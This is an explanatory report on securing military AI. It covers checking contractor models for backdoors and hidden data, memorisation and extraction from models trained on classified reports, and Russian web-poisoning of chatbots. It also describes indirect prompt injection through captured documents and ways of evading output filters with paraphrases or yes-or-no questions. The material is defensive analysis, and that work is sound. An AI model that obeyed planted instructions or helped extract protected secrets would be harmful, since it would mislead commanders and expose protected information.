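The main weakness is that simulated battlefields differ from real ones. Macaulay notes that sophisticated Western drones can fail in unpredictable local conditions and under electronic attack. Kant, of Enabled Intelligence, says that a simulation can't reproduce every kind of weather and terrain, though he has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells real footage.

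The army should therefore judge synthetic images by whether they improve detection in real ones. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 200 real launchers under snow. If it finds 110 after engineers add 5,000 synthetic images to its training set, those images have helped. If it still finds 80 but now finds nearly every launcher in new synthetic images, the training has only improved its performance on the simulation.

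A simulation built from public photographs exposes little secret footage, although the choice of scenes shows which vehicles the army wants to find. A generator trained on the million real images is riskier because it may reproduce some of them. Either can also repeat one error across thousands of images. If someone gives the simulated launcher the wrong outline, by accident or on purpose, every image of it will be wrong.

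The invented army would probably do best to use an enclave and give its contractor a small set of synthetic images. The contractor can debug its code on 1,000 synthetic images at its own office, then submit the code for training on the real ones. Because the contractor couldn't spot bad labels this way, the army could let a few of the contractor's engineers view a sample of real images inside the enclave.

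### Checking the model before it leaves

The finished model has to leave the enclave even if the images don't, and it may carry some of them with it. Models can retain some training data by accident, and a dishonest developer can hide images in the file. If one byte in each of the detector's 50 million parameters could hold hidden data without hurting its accuracy, the file could conceal 50 full images of one megabyte each, or 1,000 pictures of single vehicles at 50 kilobytes each. Rounding the parameters to fewer digits destroys data hidden in the dropped digits, usually with little loss of accuracy. The army should also accept only file formats that store nothing but numbers, because opening some model files can run a program.

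The contractor's code could also have planted a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues got their most consistent backdoors by interfering with the training process, and an enclave gives any outside developer the same opportunity. The army should therefore read the code, start the final training run itself and use only the frozen version of the data. It should then test the model on images that the code has never processed and separate the results by type of vehicle and terrain, because a detector that misses only launchers can still have a good average score.

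The contractor shouldn't receive unlimited test scores, since a developer can use them to tune a model to one set of test images. Suppose the contractor tests 100 versions of a detector on 1,000 launchers, and each version has a true detection rate of 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, chance alone will give the best version a score of about 74 per cent. The army can avoid this by using a second set of images for the final test and running that test only once.

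Someone must also decide whether the model can be classified lower than the images it was trained on. If the army follows the NSA's general rule that output keeps the classification of its input, an uncleared contractor can't receive a model trained on Secret images unless an official approves its release. Ukraine checks British companies under its export controls before they start training, so that check can't cover the finished model. The ministry doesn't appear to have published the tests a model must pass before it leaves Avengers Labs.

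The enemy may obtain the model as well as the contractor. If a drone comes down behind enemy lines, the enemy may be able to copy its detector and test camouflage against it as often as they like. The army can reduce the loss by giving each drone a model that recognises only the targets its mission requires.

After approving a model, the army records which code and which version of the data produced it, then signs the model file. A drone should load only models with a valid signature. If the contractor changes a line of code and retrains the model, the army has to repeat the checks.

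## Training models on classified data

A detector that leaves the enclave may retain some of its training images, but extracting them takes technical skill. Trying to extract secrets from a language model trained on intelligence reports is much easier, because any user can ask for them in plain English.

Suppose the invented army wants a language model to help its analysts use 50,000 intelligence reports. One report says that an informant in an enemy brigade expects its launchers to move on Tuesday. If the army lets the model read this report when an analyst asks about the brigade, the system first checks her permissions, then copies the report into the model's input. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Once the session ends and the system deletes the text, the model no longer has the report, and the system must check the next user's permissions before providing it again.

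Training a model on a classified report slightly changes billions of its parameters. No single parameter stores a fact from the report, such as an informant's identity or a date, and the same parameters also help the model write grammatical sentences. Attribute-based access control compares a user's attributes with the label on a report. Facts inside a model have no labels, so the army can only decide who may use the whole model.

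### The plan reported in March 2026

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, language models on classified networks had processed such data but had not been trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, engineers would train a copy of a commercial model on secret data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the trained models performed. It is unclear who would own the trained copy, which could contain much of the information in the data.

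Training on classified data is expected to help a model give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events never made public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. An analyst might ask what an enemy brigade usually does after it cancels leave. A search might not find the answer, because it could depend on a pattern across hundreds of old reports that no single report describes.

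Jennifer Swanson, the US Army software official, had earlier given a different reason for training on military data. She considered the open internet poisoned, so in Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, she proposed training a language model on a verified military data set in a secure environment instead. The March plan would not avoid internet data, because it starts with copies of commercial models already trained on it.

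Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thinks the danger of secrets reaching the public is manageable, because only the military would use the versions trained on classified data. He is more concerned about leaks within the department. If everyone there used the same model, it could give some of them information they weren't cleared to see. For example, a supply clerk using the same model as an informant's handler could learn about the informant through a legitimate account.

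### What has happened since March

The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that any company has trained a language model on classified data. Most news coverage has been about running models on classified networks, where they can process classified documents.

OpenAI already had such an agreement when the March plan became public. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company manages their safety controls with help from its cleared staff, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. The army's threat assessment should include those employees as possible insider threats, even if they never train a model.

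On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) omits Oracle and lists only seven companies. The agreements cover cloud environments that the department calls Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for its most sensitive data, including Top Secret material. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), it was unclear whether all eight were already authorised to operate in these environments.

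The Intercept obtained Pentagon contracts with AI companies through a lawsuit. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes, which later became the basis for tools on its classified networks. Many of the roughly 400 pages are heavily redacted, and OpenAI's was the only contract on classified deployment that the Intercept had obtained when it published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

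The rules are clearer for unclassified work. According to Fortune (2026), the military version of ChatGPT, which handles sensitive but unclassified information, keeps data within its own environment and doesn't use it for training.

After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, the Pentagon moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies' models by September, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Palantir's Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael told reporters it had been a mistake to rely on a single model.

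Replacing a model is much easier if it only uses classified documents as reference material and isn't trained on them, because the new model can use the same documents. Training on classified data has to be repeated for each new model. With four suppliers each releasing a new version every three months, and two classification levels, the department would need 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 training runs a year. It would also have to guard or destroy every old version.

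Tools for training models inside classified networks are becoming commercial products. In December, the software company Salesforce launched Missionforce Foundry, which it says can train models in classified environments and on networks with no outside connection, according to Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026). This would help keep the data and the model inside the network, but it would not prevent the model from revealing to one authorised user what it had learned from another's files.

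### Memorisation and extraction

A model memorises training data when it retains specific parts that can later appear in its answers. Extraction means getting that data out by questioning the model. Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest.

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a limit on memorisation by training small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes if the same rate applied. The invented army's 50,000 reports, at 4 kilobytes each, take up only 0.2 gigabytes. The model would also need capacity for what it had learned from public text, but the army can't assume that the reports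 are too large a collection to memorise.

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Fine-tuning on repeated records can be especially risky. *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such fine-tuning raised the leakage of sensitive records from 0–5 per cent to 60–75 per cent. The models in that study were small, so the exact figures may not hold for the ones the Pentagon uses.

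Large commercial models can also reproduce long texts despite their safeguards. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered about 77 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

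A famous book is an extreme case because the web is full of copies and quotations, while most secret reports exist in only a few copies. But an important secret, such as the position of a headquarters, may appear in a hundred reports by different people, and deleting duplicate files doesn't remove the repetition when each author has worded it differently. The facts that most need protection may therefore be among the easiest to extract from a model.

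The army can measure how much a model retains before training one on real secrets. In a trial on unclassified data, it could add 100 invented facts once each, another 100 ten times each and a third 100 a hundred times each. It would then question the trained model about all 300, and about 100 similar facts left out of the training data. If the model gets 2 of the omitted facts right by luck and 40 of the most repeated ones, it has clearly retained some of its training data. If it gets only 2 right in each of those two groups, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, since a more skilful questioner might extract more.

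### Retrieval limited by the user's permissions

With retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to a model that hasn't been trained on them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how this can preserve need-to-know restrictions. For example, an analyst who works on Iraq might ask about American warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library of documents for her job and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on a secure server, which writes the answer. Many such systems then erase the question and the answer. If she asks about informants in China, the system finds nothing in her library, and the model has never been trained on documents about them.

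The system usually searches by meaning as well as by keyword. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It does the same with the question and looks for the closest matches. The embeddings need the same protection as the documents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed 92 per cent of short passages exactly from their embeddings.

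A retrieval system should apply the user's permissions before it searches. Suppose an analyst may open 6,000 of the army's 50,000 reports. If the system searches only those, it can give the model the ten that best match her question. If it searches all 50,000 and then removes the ones she may not open, it might remove nine of the ten best matches. She would get a poorer answer, and she could infer from the gap that the army holds secret material on the subject. The system also must not reuse an answer it prepared for a colleague with wider access.

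Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, calls the basic difficulty a "Catch-22". A model given enough information to be useful may contain too much, but one given less can't do its job. Retrieval lets the army set this balance for each user, but the difficulty remains. An analyst with access to 6,000 reports will not learn about a pattern visible only in the other 44,000. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, warns that training a model on all of an agency's secrets would destroy the compartments that separate them. His company prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative, but his point is sound regardless.

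Retrieval also depends on accurate labels, and the Pentagon admits that many of its own are wrong. In a memorandum of October 2026, it blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that prevent others from using the data, and orders a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, also cites Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, who thinks automation could reduce mislabelling but could also spread mistakes faster.

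Somebody can also plant a false document for the system to find, which is a danger for any system that acts on incoming data.

### Harmless records that together reveal a secret

Even perfect labels don't prevent aggregation, in which records that are harmless separately reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an enemy knows that a brigade's headquarters is in one of 64 villages. Records of fuel deliveries could narrow the list to 16, visits by radio technicians to 4, and food orders to one, even though none of these records mentions the headquarters.

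Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, gives a similar example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to properly protected data on maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment readiness and deployments. When a user asks which units are likely to have problems in the next 60 days, the system combines this data into a list of the army's weak points, which none of the original documents contained. Lee's example is hypothetical, and his company sells security products, but human analysts have always been able to make such inferences. AI makes the process much faster and opens it to people without an analyst's training.

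Limiting retrieval by permissions can't prevent records from revealing sensitive information in combination if the user is allowed to open each one. Wallin warns that an enemy could also infer sensitive information from separately declassified pieces, and that faster declassification might accelerate the problem.

American rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the items reveal something more when combined. This is harder to apply to AI because a system may produce a new combination for every question. The army can give the answer a higher classification than its sources and show it only to users cleared for that level. It can't ban combinations outright, because commanders need some of them, such as a forecast of which units will be short of parts.

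The army can also ask a few trusted analysts to try to work out ten known secrets using an ordinary user's account. If they find the headquarters, the army can restrict the fuel records, which would leave four villages where it could be instead of one. The army should repeat the exercise whenever it adds a data set, because a new record that is harmless on its own may reveal a secret when combined with the existing data.

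### One model for each classification level

If the army still wants to train on classified data, it can train separate models for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret data and let people use only the models their clearance permits. This prevents someone with a Secret clearance from querying a model trained on Top Secret reports, but it does not enforce need-to-know within a level, because everyone with a Top Secret clearance would use the same model.

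Training a separate model for every set of permissions would soon become unmanageable. If Top Secret data has 10 compartments and a user may have access to any combination of them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including access to none. Engineers could instead train 10 small add-ons to one shared model, one for each compartment, and load only those the user is allowed to access. This would require far less training, but add-ons trained separately may work badly together and would miss patterns that connect two compartments. Training an add-on for a compartment with only 200 reports is also likely to involve repeating the same facts, which encourages memorisation.

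The army would notice a leak when a user received a correct, specific answer about a compartment she couldn't access. Users are unlikely to report such answers reliably, so testers should log in with limited accounts and ask about compartments those accounts can't access.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Engineers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise to the total. Let M be the training method, D a data set, and D′ the same data set with one record added or removed. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

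Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. An enemy who was 50 per cent sure that the army had trained on a particular report could become at most 73 per cent sure by studying the model.

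The guarantee applies to a single record, however, and a secret may appear in many. For a fact in 100 reports, an ε of 1 per report adds up to 100, and the factor e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits. The model may not leak the fact, but the guarantee no longer sets a useful limit. To get back to a factor of 2.7 for all 100 reports together, the army would need ε = 0.01 for each, which requires much more noise.

Noise also makes models less accurate. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that the company trained from the start with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google's researchers prompted the model with passages from its training data, they found no detectable memorisation. The table compares its scores on three standard tests with those of Gemma 3, a similar Google model of about the same size trained without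 differential privacy.

| Test | With differential privacy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-e) | 51.8 | 73.0 |
| Factual trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

The loss was small for everyday reasoning and very large for factual recall, as one would expect from a method that keeps a model from depending on any single record. Differential privacy would therefore suit an army that wants a model to learn the usual format of a report or a pattern common to thousands of reports, but it is a poor choice for remembering what one informant said. Fine-tuning an existing model this way would probably lose less accuracy than training one from the start, because the model has already learned grammar and general knowledge from public text. The rare facts in the secret reports would still be hard to learn.

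### Filtering answers and removing knowledge

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It can catch a codename or grid reference that appears by accident, but it needs a list of what to block, and that list is worth stealing. A determined user can also try to evade the filter by asking for a paraphrase or translation. Yes-or-no questions are another way around it. If a headquarters could be in any of a million grid squares, 20 correct answers are enough to find the right one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. None of those answers contains a grid reference for the filter to block. The army should therefore watch for users who ask long series of related questions, especially after the filter has blocked an answer.

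Unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model, is useful in principle when someone discovers that the training data contained a report it shouldn't have. Engineers train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted information but keeps its other abilities. The model may still contain the information, however. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that models still had, on average, 21 per cent of the knowledge that methods of this kind were meant to remove. Rounding each parameter to four bits raised the figure to 83 per cent. Unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding erased most of the change.

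Armies may round a model's parameters to make it small enough to run on a tablet or a drone. If an army tests only the full model and then ships a rounded copy, users could regain access to the secret. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the report, which could take weeks for a large model. If the system retrieves the report instead of being trained on it, the army deletes the report, its embeddings and any saved answers that used it.

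The table compares the choices.

| Choice | Main weakness | Sign of failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per level | No need to know within a level | Correct answers about another compartment | Jargon and procedures that everyone at that level may know |
| Retrieval limited by permissions | Wrong labels and aggregation | An answer uses a report the user may not open | Secret facts and facts that change often |
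| Differential privacy | Weak protection for repeated facts and poor recall of rare ones | The model knows planted facts better than omitted ones | Patterns across many records |
| Output filter | Rephrased or divided questions | A blocked user keeps asking in other words | Catching accidental disclosures |
| Removal after training | The knowledge may return | A rounded or retrained copy gives the old answer | A temporary measure until the army can retrain |

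The invented army should keep its secrets in documents and use retrieval to supply them to the model. If the model struggles with military abbreviations, engineers can fine-tune it on reports with names, places and dates removed, and test it with planted facts before anyone uses it. An output filter is worth adding because accidental disclosures are common and a filter costs little.

The army would then lose some of the benefit that makes the Pentagon's plan attractive, because its model would not learn patterns spread across all 50,000 reports. If those patterns matter enough, the army could train a second model on the full set and restrict it to the six analysts who are already allowed to read every report. When they find something useful, they can write it up as a new report, with its own label, for the people who need it.

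## Protecting the live data that feeds a battlefield management system

A false report in a retrieval system's library can produce a false answer even if nobody has touched the model. An enemy can likewise deceive a detector that scans live video, or the battlefield management system that puts its detections on a map, just by changing the input.

### How a sound model gives a wrong answer

The enemy can attack the data at the sensors. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. A drone that receives spoofed satellite signals calculates the wrong position, and the vehicles it films then appear in the wrong place on the map. Ukraine uses spoofing to send Russian Shahed attack drones off course, and some have strayed into Belarus. A wooden replica of a launcher can also deceive a detector, without any electronics.

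An enemy can also use a stolen account to send a false report, or delay a true one. If jamming delays a message by 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres from its reported position when the message arrives.

An enemy can also attack a system that uses a language model by planting a document where its retrieval system will find it, perhaps on a public website or on a laptop left behind for capture. The document may contain a false claim, or hidden instructions that the model follows as if its user had typed them.

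### Checking a report, cheapest test first

When the invented army's system receives a report of a launcher at a crossroads, it first checks the sender's account and signature. This authentication stops an outsider from posing as a drone unit, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen a soldier's unlocked tablet. Finch, who works for Everfox, a seller of cross-domain technology, argues in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that a network should treat all incoming content as untrusted and verify it continuously.

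The system then compares the time someone saw the launcher with the time the report arrived. An enemy who records a genuine signed message and sends it again the next day can pass the signature check, so each message needs a serial number that lets the server refuse repeats. Many devices set their clocks by satellite, so spoofing the satellite signal can falsify the time as well as the position.

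The next check is whether a report is physically plausible. If the same launcher was reported 30 kilometres away five minutes earlier, it would have had to travel at 360 kilometres an hour, so either one report is wrong or there are two launchers. A patient spoofer can avoid such jumps by shifting a drone's apparent position gradually. A shift of one metre a second looks harmless, but it produces a 600-metre error after ten minutes. The drone can detect this by comparing its calculated position with landmarks in its own video.

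If a report passes the checks, the system looks for an independent source to confirm it, such as a radar track. It then shows the operator where each item came from and how old it is. If a feed keeps failing the checks, the system isolates it.

A strike in the war with Iran shows the danger of old data. A US missile hit an Iranian elementary school, and more than 150 people died. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had created the coordinates from intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Critics initially suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who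 blame humans. Whether humans or AI were at fault, a date beside each target showing when someone last checked it would have warned officers, though somebody would still have had to act on the warning.

### What a second report is worth

If two sources are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second copies the first, both are wrong 5 per cent of the time, which is 20 times as often. An analyst may not know whether the second source copied the first. If there is a one in five chance that it did, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.2 per cent. That is much lower than the 5 per cent for one source alone, but nearly five times the figure for two sources known to be independent.

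An officer who reads a report of a launcher also needs to know how rare launchers are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are launchers, and a source recognises 95 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. It will report 95 real launchers and 495 false ones, so 16 per cent of its reports are right. The table shows the probability that a vehicle is a launcher when several such sources report one.

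| Reports of a launcher | If all are independent | If the others copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 78% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 16% |

Data fusion, the merging of reports about the same object, can hide this kind of copying. Fusion is hard to avoid when an army has so much data. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military drew on satellites, intercepted signals and other sources in the Iran war, through software from contractors such as Palantir. Suppose a drone crew reports a launcher, a neighbouring unit copies the marker with rounded coordinates, and an allied analyst mentions it in a summary an hour later. The fusion software receives three reports with different authors, times and positions. If it treats them as independent, it shows the commander 99 per cent confidence when the correct figure is 16 per cent.

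Fusion can also make a position look too precise. If two independent measurements each have a typical error of 100 metres, their average has a typical error of 100/√2, or about 71 metres. If the second measurement is a copy of the first, the error is still 100 metres, but software that treats the two as independent will draw a search area half the proper size. A more cautious method, covariance intersection, doesn't assume that the measurements are independent, so it would keep the estimated error at 100 metres.

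The army can identify copied reports by giving each original observation a number that every copy keeps. The software can then count observations instead of reports. This fails when somebody retypes a report and leaves out the number, so analysts should also look for shared mistakes. If three reports misspell a village's name in the same way, they probably come from one source.

The same deception can mislead several sources even if their errors are independent. Two drones flown by different units may both film a wooden decoy launcher, and both units may report it as real. A thermal camera is more likely to expose the decoy, because it gives off no engine heat unless the enemy has added a heater to imitate it.

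### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because a single mistaken inference had come to look like established intelligence. During the war with Iran, a report had circulated in the military that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September).

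According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's story, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

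The published accounts describe an error, and none mentions a forged document, a spoofed signal or any other enemy deception. They differ slightly on the source of the error. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that an analyst misidentified the material, while most of the others blame the chatbot.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Nobody has disclosed exactly what the chatbot misidentified or which checks the report went through, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

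The claim may have seemed believable because something similar had recently happened. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) describes reports that a US team stopped a ship off Sri Lanka and seized Chinese-made parts that can make missiles more accurate. But few merchant ships carry nuclear components, so even a fairly accurate method of spotting them would produce mostly false alarms, as with the launchers.

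The format made the mistake harder to see. The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Commanders would have known what to check if a line at the top had stated that a chatbot inferred the cargo from a manifest. Anyone who saw both the chatbot's answer and the formal report would also have needed to know that they came from the same source.

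CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, which also summarizes the story, adds that several of them thought AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. The United States has no common standard for verifying what these tools produce. Until it does, a command can at least require a person to open the original evidence before anyone acts on a report written with AI.

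### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, appears to be trying to put false claims where chatbots will pick them up. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

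Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources and produces no original content. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts its size at 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. A retrieval system that rates a claim by how many sites repeat it could therefore count one state news item as 150 separate sources.

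Studies disagree about how well this works. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* describes a March 2025 test in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gave ten chatbots 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The study put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The article also describes its own test, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called two of NewsGuard's stories false.

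Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, from the researchers with the smaller estimate, adds that most of the references to Pravda sites debunked them. The references were concentrated on subjects that mainstream outlets covered poorly. The article concludes that chatbots turn to dubious sites because they find little else, a situation known as a data void, and not because Russia has successfully manipulated them.

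The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard based its questions on stories the network had already spread, so its figure measures how chatbots handle the network's chosen subjects, not how often an ordinary user would encounter the network's claims. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots at different times. Neither tested a military system, and Alyukov and colleagues call their own analysis small-scale.

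The data-void explanation is less reassuring for an army than for the public. Ordinary users mostly ask about subjects that many newspapers cover, but an intelligence analyst may ask about a village bridge or a particular ship's cargo, which only two web pages may mention. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that hostile states may be targeting such gaps deliberately. AI also makes the gaps easier to fill. Recorded Future warns in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, that Chinese counterintelligence could use the technology to make open sources less valuable to foreign analysts.

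A retrieval system can block known propaganda sites, much as the developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data. But blocking will miss new domains and claims that have reached more respectable sites, including Wikipedia. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes how, once enough fringe outlets have spread a story, AI systems that summarise those outlets can reinforce it.

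The invented army should therefore trace an important claim to its first publication before counting the sites that repeat it. If the only source is one the army doesn't trust, the system should report to the analyst that it found no reliable evidence. The army should still keep the page, because other analysts may need to know what the enemy is claiming.

### Hidden instructions in documents

A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents together as text, and it can't reliably distinguish commands from other text. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in a document, perhaps in tiny letters that a human reader won't notice. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, doesn't require access to the model or its training data.

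Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on ordinary products. ExecutiveGov describes one experiment that made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and another that hijacked a smart home system. In a military system, a captured document might contain an instruction for the model to leave one brigade out of its summary. The omission could be harder to notice than a leak because the rest of the summary would be correct.

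Filters for suspicious phrases help, but an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways, so it is better to limit what the model can do, as with AI agents that read outside material. The invented army could use one model to read captured documents and fill in a fixed form with the vehicle type, grid square and time. That model would have no access to other files and could not send messages. A second model, which can search the army's own reports, would receive the form but not the captured documents.

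Such a form has no field for an instruction to send secret files to an outside address. A false vehicle type would still fit, so the information needs the same checks as any other report. The form also leaves out detail that an analyst might want, such as the tone of an order or a note in the margin, so a person should read the most important documents.

One sign of an attack is that the system does something nobody requested, such as searching for an unrelated unit. The army can also ask the system the same question with and without a suspect document. If a brigade disappears from the summary only when that document is present, someone should read the document in full.

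### How much checking there is time for

Targets can move while the army checks a report. Suppose a source like the one in the table reports 100 launchers, of which 16 are real. If the army fires at once, it hits 16 launchers and 84 other vehicles. If it waits six minutes for an independent source of the same quality, that source confirms about 15 of the launchers and 4 of the other vehicles. If half the confirmed vehicles have driven away by then, the army hits about 8 launchers and 2 other vehicles.

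How strictly a report is checked should depend on how it will be used. A second check before a strike is clearly worth the wait. The delay lets half the launchers escape attack, but firing at once would mean hitting 84 vehicles that might belong to civilians or to the army itself. One report is enough for a warning to take cover, because a false alarm only puts soldiers in a trench for a few minutes.

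### When a feed becomes suspect

An automatic cut-off is the fastest response to a suspect feed, but it may do more harm than the deception it is meant to stop. Suppose an enemy gets false data into a feed on 5 days in 1,000. The cut-off works on 4 of those days, but also triggers by mistake on 2 per cent of the other 995, or about 20 days. The unit would lose a good feed five times for every deception it avoided.

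An enemy who learns what triggers the cut-off wouldn't need a convincing deception to deprive a unit of its live data. Sending a few impossible positions just before an attack would be enough. Cut-offs that cluster before enemy attacks are a sign of this.

The army can reduce the damage by cutting off only the functions that depend on the suspect data. If a drone's position is doubtful, the system can stop using it to calculate coordinates for a strike but keep showing the video. The cut-off should expire after a few minutes unless a person renews it. The crew can stop relying on a reading without knowing whether a fault or an attack caused the problem.

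A warning keeps the feed available and leaves the decision to the operator, but the operator may ignore it. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. If most warnings are false, operators will have more reason to dismiss them.

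A warning is more useful if it includes an action the operator can take. In 2023 an international pilots' federation warned of warships contacting aircraft and of possible interference with satellite navigation and altimeters. It told pilots not to answer the ships and to report the contact to air traffic control immediately, according to The Washington Times (2023). A battlefield system could similarly prompt a drone crew to check the drone's position against a bridge visible in its video before sending coordinates.

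The remaining choice is to fall back on data the unit already has, such as a map stored on a tablet, video sent directly from a nearby drone, or a paper map. Ukrainian units had to do some of this on 24 July 2025, when a fault took down the Starlink satellite network for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said units carried out combat missions without video feeds and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt, although the cable limits their range and can break.

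No public exercise appears to have compared these three responses under the same conditions. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers lost access to parts of the new command system and others kept whiteboard maps, which suggests that simple backups remain useful. But a paper map starts to go out of date as soon as someone draws it, and soldiers who never practise with one will be slow to use it in an emergency.

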